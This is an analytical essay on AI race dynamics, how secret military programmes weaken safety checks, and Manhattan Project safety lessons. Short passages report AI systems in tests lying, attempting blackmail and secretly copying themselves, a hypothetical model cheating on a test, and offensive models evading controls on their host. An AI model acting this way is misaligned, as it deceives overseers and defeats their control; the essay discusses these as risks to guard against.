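Governments may accept more risk in a race when they know more about each other. In much of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 2, and an e of 1 (meaning each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster), the model gives no risk if nobody knows even their own capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both teams know both capabilities.

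This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that a lead only improves a state's chances. The more a small lead improves those chances, the more "decisive" the race. Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners on safety. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart take more care, while those that find they are close cut corners. In the paper's simulation, public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer up to a fairly high level of decisiveness and more dangerous beyond it.

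Their best example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can start a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it concerns how many missiles the two countries built rather than how carefully they built them.

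The race to build frontier AI may be highly decisive. If a laboratory can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, a state that spends more or tests less can expect to gain from it. Knowing that a rival was close would then be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could have the same effect, because states act on how decisive they believe a race to be.

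The models above let each side choose only once, so neither can respond to a rival's restraint. Information becomes more useful when the sides can watch each other and react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. Both stop before the risk grows too large if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster if the news arrives too slowly. Trust matters too, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop has no reason to stop itself. But when trust is moderate, faster news can do harm, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

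A government may cut corners if it learns that a rival is just behind, but proof that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. A treaty would ideally provide that proof without revealing exactly how advanced each side was. This would be difficult because an inspector who can tell that a training run has stopped will probably learn something about what it had produced.

A safety warning can intensify a race, because a competitor may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own system and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from rivals speeding up, so they keep quiet more often. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too, it will warn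 only when the defensive benefit outweighs the extra racing, and such warnings make everyone safer on average. But if a government pays laboratories to report dangers, some may do so for the money even when the extra racing outweighs the benefit.

Laboratories seem to react to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A military rival would presumably give at least as much attention to a warning about a dangerous model.

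### Can safety research make a race riskier?

Research that makes AI safer can encourage people to use it sooner, as better brakes may encourage a driver to go faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can each deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. A modest safety improvement may lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise not have deployed, and the total risk can rise. Larger improvements eventually reduce it.

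Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy dangerous AI systems, so making those systems safer does little to increase their willingness. If this is right, the case for safety research is strongest in the kind of militarised race that supporters of this research fear.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the simple racing model about close races. In their model, the most dangerous competitor can be one that is somewhat behind but still able to win. They compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but could win by cutting a corner. A runner level with the leader has less need to cheat, and one hopelessly behind gives up. So when enmity is high, keeping a capable rival slightly behind may be more dangerous than letting it catch up. This is a reason not to assume that a larger American lead is always safer, though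 the model doesn't establish whether China is far enough behind to give up or close enough to gamble.

Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), are more optimistic about safety research. They model two firms whose technology advances while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the technology gets ahead. Both firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high, the leader slows down and waits for safety to catch up, because a disaster would end its profits too. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but hidden capabilities make it harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But restraint depends on both sides recognising the danger, and a government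 that underestimated it would race.

Rendall and colleagues argue that even competing governments have a reason to share ways of keeping AI under control, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But they expect a race to make this harder by leaving less time for alignment research and making both sides more secretive. Governments that tried to be responsible would also disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious of them could decide the outcome for everyone. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one made the mistake.

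A leader could also offer to share some discoveries if a weaker rival gives up one dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such an agreement and finds that, when the benefit of leading is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither very small nor very large. A government that waits to negotiate until it is far ahead may therefore miss its best opportunity.

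### Do real states behave like this?

These models assume that a state makes a single, consistent choice, but the American government does not always do so. In 2026 it told its armed forces to adopt AI faster but also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Rendall and colleagues note that it has also relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. Such divisions can slow a race, but they can also start one that the country as a whole would rather avoid. A company may want government contracts and lighter regulation, and an official may want a larger budget. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people in the technology industry exaggerate the Chinese threat for such reasons.

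People may also weigh the risks differently than the models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

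The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, although the evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned that analysis, and their players risked only a setback to themselves, not a disaster for everyone. Even so, the results suggest that leaders might respond more to a rival's latest move than to a careful estimate of the danger. Estimates like the 10% and 20% above would then influence the decision less than they do in the models.

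Another doubtful assumption is that the race has one winner. Rivals could steal a new system or copy it within months, and a state that expected this would have less reason to take a large risk to be first. But a race with no clear winner can also be dangerous, because the losers keep building. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that overall risk rose when their model let the loser's precautions, and not only the winner's, affect the chance of disaster. Each side had less reason to be careful, because its caution protected everyone but reduced only its own chances of winning.

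Only some kinds of safety work slow AI development. Armed forces have little use for a system that ignores its instructions or invents targets, so even a government in a hurry has a reason to fund work that makes AI more reliable. A race should do less damage to that work than is implied by models of a race that assume all safety measures slow development. Other precautions do cause delay, such as a two-month outside review or a decision to stop training because a test gave a strange result. If the system is sound, these steps only delay it, and officials cannot be sure beforehand whether it is. A government that fears losing a race is most likely to give up these precautions, which make up much of the safety margin.

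## What in a secret military programme weakens safety checks?

Even without military involvement, AI companies race one another, hide their next models and sometimes ignore staff who object. Military direction can make these problems worse. For example, an employee who leaks classified material risks prison rather than a lawsuit for breaking a company's confidentiality agreement. Military direction also adds new problems, because a state can exempt its own projects from rules it sets for others and armed forces want AI for unusually dangerous work.

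Secrecy, haste and military purpose often go together, but each can occur without the others. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, was hurried, but it had a civilian purpose and federal auditors reported on it in 2021. An army may spend ten years openly testing a truck. A government could therefore remove one of these causes of weak safety checks and leave the others in place.

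| What goes wrong | Main cause | What would reveal it in an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people look for errors | Secrecy | Outside researchers lose access to the newest models |
| Warnings do not reach the people who decide | Secrecy | Leaders approve a model without seeing the tests it failed |
| Testing ends on a fixed date | Haste | The launch date stays the same after a bad result |
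| The developer approves its own work | Government control | Nobody outside the programme can stop a launch |
| Injured people cannot sue | Government control and secrecy | Contracts or secrecy claims block lawsuits |
| Staff do not object | Military hierarchy | People who object lose promotions or clearances |
| Experts leave or cannot join | Military purpose and secrecy | Safety teams lose senior people after a military contract |
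| The system does riskier work | Military purpose | Contracts reward fewer refusals and less human approval |

### Fewer people to find errors

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that the builders of the first AGI will keep it secret for months. Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether it was aligned, and the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak. The group estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the models. That range is a guess, and outsiders with limited access may find less than the engineers who built a system. But outsiders have less reason to overlook a system's faults, because their careers do not depend on its success.

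The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies typically have a new frontier capability for three to nine months before they announce it. Military classification would probably lengthen this delay and make it harder for an employee to end it by speaking out.

Secrecy also improves safety by helping to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The AI Futures Project would keep the weights secret but publish what the models can do, together with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. This openness would give foreign spies more ways in, and news of a breakthrough might make a rival hurry. The essay's author once opposed openness because of its effect on rivals, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway.

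*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* describes a 1989 argument by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz that openness also produces better technology, and that in the long run secrecy harms a country more than it helps, even in competition with an adversary. A government that expects the AI race to end within a few years may not care about these long-term effects.

### Leaders who do not know, or prefer not to

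Secret programmes divide their work into compartments, so people know only what their job requires. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, points out that strict compartments make it harder for a government to carry out a coherent strategy. In an AI programme, an engineer might see a model cheat on a test without knowing that another team plans to connect the model to a weapons network. The officer who approves the connection might never learn that the model cheated.

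Leaders may also choose not to find out what their researchers are doing. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) models a manager and a researcher in a national security agency. Suppose a controversial experiment would bring the manager an average gain of 20, but approving it would bring a loss of 30 from blame (the numbers are invented). A manager who knows about the experiment will forbid it. If secrecy lets a manager who doesn't know about it escape four-fifths of the blame, the loss falls to 6, and the manager is 14 better off not knowing. The manager then has no reason to check on the researcher, even if checking takes no effort and both of them want the same thing for the country.

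Joseph and Poznansky's main example is MKULTRA, which the CIA began in 1953 because it feared that the Soviet Union and China had mastered mind control. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist in charge, had LSD given to people without their knowledge. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had several opportunities to learn what Gottlieb was doing but never asked. Gottlieb eventually decided that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful, and later destroyed the programme's files on the orders of another director, Richard Helms. The case shows that a leader can have full authority over a programme and still not act as a check on it, but it does not show that secret programmes usually go wrong, since Joseph and Poznansky chose it to illustrate their theory.

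The same kind of secrecy helped produce CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. Air Force officials worried that the project would look like a waste of money and conflict with President Eisenhower's policy on the peaceful use of space, but the CIA could fund it with less scrutiny. Secrecy can protect any unpopular idea, perhaps including a slow and expensive method of making AI safe.

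A secret organisation can also pass warnings up quickly if its leaders want to hear them. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. But CRITIC carries warnings about foreign threats, and officials may be less eager to hear that their own project is dangerous.

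### Deadlines and self-approval

A company that postpones a launch may lose customers. In a military programme, the deadline may instead come from an intelligence estimate of when a rival will finish, and testers may not have clearance to examine that estimate. An election or a budget vote can also set the date. Such deadlines can slip, as the January memo's July deadline for demonstrations did. But even a deadline that the programme misses can shorten testing, because testing usually comes near the end.

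A public budget could ease this pressure. Frontier companies have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power and must keep investors interested to pay for it. A government programme could keep an unsafe model off the market for a year without going bankrupt. It would lose much of this advantage if its future funding depended mainly on how much people used its systems, as under the January memo.

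Government control also affects who can block a project on safety grounds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets binding safety rules for civilian power plants. Nuclear weapons facilities have a separate safety board, but the Department of Energy, which runs the facilities, must only respond to the board's recommendations and can reject them. Ordinary government auditors might not help much either. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that they have enough expertise in AI, and secrecy can keep them out altogether. In 2001 a senior official at the Government Accountability Office said the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

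AI companies also mostly judge their own models, so a government takeover would remove less independent review than it would in nuclear power. A takeover could even raise standards. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. A single national project could apply one threshold for stopping work to everyone, though a badly chosen threshold would then affect all the work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the power to block training runs, and that the people who estimate risks be separate from those who manage them.

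Military rules can be stricter than the AI industry's. The Department of War has a long-standing safety standard, MIL-STD-882, that requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and defines how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to replace such standards with vaguer ones. They note that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed formal methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

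An arms race does not always prevent strict standards. Khlaaf and Myers West put much of the blame on technologists who decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. Starr thought democratic institutions should make that choice. But a numerical limit is useful only if engineers can estimate how often a system will fail. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a careful project would probably have to pause.

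### Lawsuits and objections

The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to look for faults, but military contractors in the United States are partly protected from it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This encourages contractors to report known dangers but gives them less reason to look for new ones. Courts might not extend the same protection to frontier AI, since nobody can specify precisely how a model will behave. Congress or a contract could still provide it, and *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard) lists liability shields among the inducements a government could offer.

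Secrecy can also keep evidence out of court. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. Keeping some reports private could improve safety, because witnesses may speak more freely if nobody can use their words against them, but only if someone inside the organisation acts on what they say.

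Armed forces train people to carry out orders quickly because hesitation can be fatal in battle. In an AI programme, the same habit could keep a junior engineer from questioning an order to continue. Even in civilian agencies with formal channels for dissent, such as the State Department, Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using them. It is unclear whether US whistleblower law protects those who do. A contractor who reports a danger must show that it is "substantial and specific", which may be impossible when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

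The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a three-person panel review technical objections, ideally with members from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any engineer halt a training run if the danger were urgent. A secret programme might resist this because a foreign agent could invent a safety concern to stop the work. A pause of more than an hour would therefore need approval from senior staff. A chain of command would be useful in such an emergency, since one order from the president could stop the whole project.

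### Staff who leave or are shut out

States want military technology from highly skilled private experts, but they also want to control those experts. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state cannot maximise both competence and control, because strict control makes experts less effective. They find that the United States has kept changing its approach to autonomous weapons for this reason. It worked jointly with companies, then regulated them lightly, then tried to build up its own expertise, and finally turned to stricter rules.

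jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, describes how this could happen in AI. In this imagined scenario, the government forces Anthropic to train a version of Claude without the refusals that the military dislikes. The work takes twice as long as usual because staff stop putting in extra effort. Senior alignment researchers leave first, since they object most strongly and can afford to go. They take with them tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that nobody has written down, such as why a training run failed or which warning signs matter. Security clearances then divide the remaining staff, and many AI researchers are foreigners who might not get one.

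Events at Google support a small part of this account. The company announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had opposed the deal and drafted rules for overseeing military contracts. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the company never evaluated the rules. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the company's military contracts. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, resigned too. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to helping people wage war, and contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI itself. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026)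 cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

These few departures from a very large company do not show that its models have become less safe. The greater worry may be that a programme can lose an informal check if the people most willing to object leave, even if it replaces their technical skills. Managers may also prefer recruits who will not object. Joseph and Poznansky argue that the CIA picked Gottlieb, who had no background in intelligence, partly because he was patriotic and had few scruples about the experiments.

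Automation could make the state less dependent on such people. jhallard compares a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research. A government could control the second much more easily, as it already controls defence contractors. It would lose less knowledge when people resigned, but fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

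### What armed forces want from AI

Military buyers have good reasons to want systems that act fast and need little supervision. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told CNAS in 2021 that armed forces feel pressure to operate at machine speed because an adversary might do so first. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that users of its targeting software had found xAI's Grok "way faster" than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Vincent. The same month, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests.

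A contract that simply calls for fewer refusals does not distinguish refusals that are faults from those that are safeguards. A model that refuses to plan the evacuation of wounded soldiers because the request mentions weapons has failed its users, but refusing to select a target from poor evidence may prevent a disaster.

Armed forces also want AI with offensive skills, and a model trained to break into an enemy's computers may be better at getting round the controls on the computers it runs on. In a CNAS essay (2026), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, calls scheming by AI systems "a new kind of insider threat", and notes that systems in tests have lied, attempted blackmail and tried to make secret copies of themselves. Armed forces do have long experience of guarding against disloyal insiders. They limit what each person can access and often require two people for a dangerous action,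 and they could apply both rules to AI.

### Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explained early on why armed forces lose control of technologies they are eager to adopt. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Better weapons may deter attacks, but they do not prevent accidents. Other countries also tend to copy new weapons quickly, and some will take less care. A successful American programme could therefore increase the danger to the United States.

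Danzig used "loss of control" more broadly than most AI researchers, to include accidents, sabotage and unexpected effects. He expected all of these from new, complex technologies that are hard to understand and interact with one another. He said nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

Danzig had little faith in the usual reassurance that a human will make the final decision. In modern battle, computers collect and combine most of the information a commander sees, so a person who approves a strike may be relying on the same error as the machine. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which includes an interview with Danzig, gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British jet as hostile, its operators did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The Army ordered Patriot units to stop using automatic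 mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot was killed.

Much of this applies to any complicated technology, but Danzig identified one specifically military problem. A company can test a self-driving car on the roads where customers will use it, whereas an army cannot fully reproduce in tests what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise it. Some faults will therefore first appear in combat, however long the tests last.

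Danzig wanted engineers to plan for failure from the start, for example by building in off switches, and wanted outsiders to look for weaknesses. He also urged the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents. His report included a checklist from the director of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. One question on the checklist, for officials to answer before they start a programme, is whether they would regret having developed the technology if someone stole or copied it. Officials in a state that is in a race could answer yes and still go ahead if they expected a rival to build the technology anyway.

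By July 2025 Danzig himself was calling for more speed. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says the Pentagon knows AI matters but needs "to get out of bed". Delay is also dangerous here, because AI can find weaknesses in software, and a country that uses it early can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them. Danzig also complains that too few senior officials have expertise in AI, and thinks they will acquire it only by working with the technology now.

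His two positions are compatible if the armed forces adopt AI early but limit what it can do until they understand how it fails. Scharre has moved in a similar direction. In a 2019 CNAS article, he warned that the perception of a race would prompt countries to rush out unsafe AI. In 2026, he wrote that the Pentagon was right to focus on speed, but that its methods for making sure AI is trustworthy would "need to catch up". Until they do, the safest uses for new models are those where a mistake is easy to notice and reverse, which include finding flaws in the military's own software but not choosing targets.

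## How did the first atomic bomb project weigh safety against speed?

The wartime Manhattan Project was secret, hurried and under military command. General Leslie Groves ran it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. At its peak it employed about one in a thousand Americans, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Its physicists recognised one way a single test might kill everyone on Earth and investigated it before testing anything, but the project was much less careful about smaller dangers.

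### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join, and he hoped to start it with the heat of a fission bomb. He asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

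Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did the calculations. Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller soon agreed. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski work through the problem in detail at Los Alamos.

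Nitrogen nuclei are hard to fuse because they are positively charged and repel one another, so they must collide at very high speed, which requires extreme heat. Air that hot cools quickly because its electrons give off X-rays, and air is largely transparent to them. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated patch gains more energy from fusion than it loses through these X-rays. The Sun stays hot because its size lets it trap radiation, and Bethe (1946) explained that even there the reactions are so slow that they would take millions of years to use up the carbon.

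The fullest available calculation is in LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it never appeared in print. In the 1946 report, the three chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. They divided the energy that hot air would lose by the energy it would gain, and called the result the safety factor. A fire could spread only if this factor fell below 1.

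*The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the report on a "disquieting feature" of its results. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin compared with the ropes of a passenger lift. But Bethe estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to only about 1 million degrees. According to the report, reaching the dangerous temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the air would lose extra heat as X-rays picked up energy from its electrons.

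They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that a more complex kind of burning remained a distant possibility. They wrote that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, argue that the physicists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere before the first test, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Bethe insisted that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. He had the better case on the missing measurements, since the calculation already assumed a very high reaction rate. He also had separate evidence from the stars, which contain the same elements at higher temperatures and do not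 burn them up quickly, though he acknowledged that estimates of those temperatures were partly theoretical.

A process that nobody had thought of was harder to rule out. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that this risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

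Later work supported Bethe. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured the reactions and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the figures. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) described a computer calculation by the Livermore weapons laboratory that deliberately exaggerated the reaction rates and assumed an explosion about 15,000 times as powerful as the first test. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

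### Compton's three in a million

The best-known detail of this story, the odds of destroying the world, is also the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the calculations met this limit. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

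The 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. In the memoir, Compton recalled a stricter rule without any odds, that nobody should ever build a bomb unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea.

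If Compton did accept a three-in-a-million risk of human extinction, the expected toll was about 7,000 deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. That is far below the limit Chauncey Starr later proposed for nuclear power. But Starr's measure treats extinction as a large number of separate deaths and leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

It would also have been very hard to show that the project met such a limit. Calculations can be wrong, and Ord points to a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that was three times as powerful as the same laboratory had predicted. If the physicists thought there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake in their argument, they could meet a limit of three in a million only if the chance of ignition, given such a mistake, was below 0.03%. They had good reasons to think this chance was very low, including the evidence from the stars, but no way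 to calculate it that precisely.

A few insiders decided what safety standard the project used. Ord notes that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe because they wanted their country to have it. He suggests the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a whistleblower, found no evidence that the scientists had told civilian leaders about the danger.

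The reassurance did not reach everyone, even inside the project. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The flash at the first test lasted so long that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Outsiders could join the discussion only after the war. Before the Navy's 1946 bomb tests in the Pacific, the physicist and Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. That March, Bethe published a plain explanation of why neither air nor water would ignite, and called for a new study before anyone tested an improved bomb.

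The project deserves credit for taking Teller's question seriously, and its answer was right. But the calculation occupied only a few physicists, and there is no sign that it delayed the bomb. Because the result was reassuring, nobody had to choose between stopping and taking the risk. The episode shows that people in a hurry can investigate a danger properly, but it does not show that they would have stopped if the answer had been less clear.

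### The Trinity test

The project had to choose between safety and speed when it set the date of the first test, Trinity. President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, on 17 July 1945, and wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. Oppenheimer later recalled "incredible pressure" to test it before the conference. The project's chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, expected thunderstorms on 16 July and preferred a later date. Rain could have washed radioactive dust from the explosion onto people nearby. Groves and Oppenheimer waited about an hour and a half for the weather to improve, then exploded the bomb at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July.

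Planning for fallout had begun late. In June two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that dust from the cloud could be dangerous far from the site. The project sent out teams to measure radiation and had about 160 soldiers ready with vehicles to evacuate residents, but it evacuated nobody. About 20 miles northeast of the site, the teams found radiation high enough to cause serious illness, and at first they did not realise that a family lived nearby.

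Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a strip almost 90 miles long. He recommended holding any future test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. But the Army had announced that an ammunition store had exploded, so local people had no reason to stop drinking rainwater collected from their roofs or milk from their cows.

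About 65,000 people lived in the counties at greatest risk. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. The figure is very uncertain because the teams had measured radiation in few places, and the researchers had to reconstruct what people had eaten and drunk 75 years earlier. Residents have also described many infant deaths in the months after the test, but the evidence for a link is mostly anecdotal. In 1990 Congress created a compensation scheme for people who lived downwind of later tests in Nevada, but did not extend it to New Mexicans near Trinity until 2025.

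The Potsdam deadline explains only part of the harm from fallout. A few more days might have brought better weather, but the bomb stood on a tower only 100 feet high, so its fireball would have drawn up radioactive soil in any weather. Secrecy probably did more harm than the deadline. An open warning would have let families leave for a week or drink clean water, without delaying the project.

### Two deaths after the surrender

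Two Los Alamos physicists died in accidents with the same plutonium core, which weighed about six kilograms. On its own, the core was slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction. Experimenters tested how close it was by gradually surrounding it with material that reflected escaping neutrons back into it. If they added too much, the core would release a burst of radiation before anyone could react.

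On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around the core by hand, late in the evening, with only a guard present. He dropped the last brick onto the pile and died from the radiation 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment. He lowered a metal half-shell over the core and used a screwdriver to keep a gap open, having left out the spacers meant to stop the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

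Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, so the war cannot have required either experiment. Wartime haste may still have contributed, because the physicists had become used to working by hand when every week seemed to matter. Slotin had also done the experiment many times without harm, which probably made the screwdriver seem safer than it was. His laboratory was also preparing for the Pacific tests that summer, but it had nine months after Daghlian's accident to end hands-on experiments of this kind. It ended them only after Slotin's accident, and experimenters then operated the equipment by remote control from a safe distance.

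### A race with one runner

Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes that many of them were Jewish refugees from Nazi persecution. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. German chemists had discovered fission only months earlier, and the German army soon had a secret nuclear project.

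Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, just as the American one was growing. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons. German officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Finally, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

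The third reason is doubtful. It comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who wrote that Heisenberg had given no final answer about whether a chain reaction could run out of control. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by that possibility but also joked about it. According to Nautilus, the decisive problem was time. Germany was apparently no more cautious than the United States, and its physicists continued smaller-scale reactor research until the end of the war.

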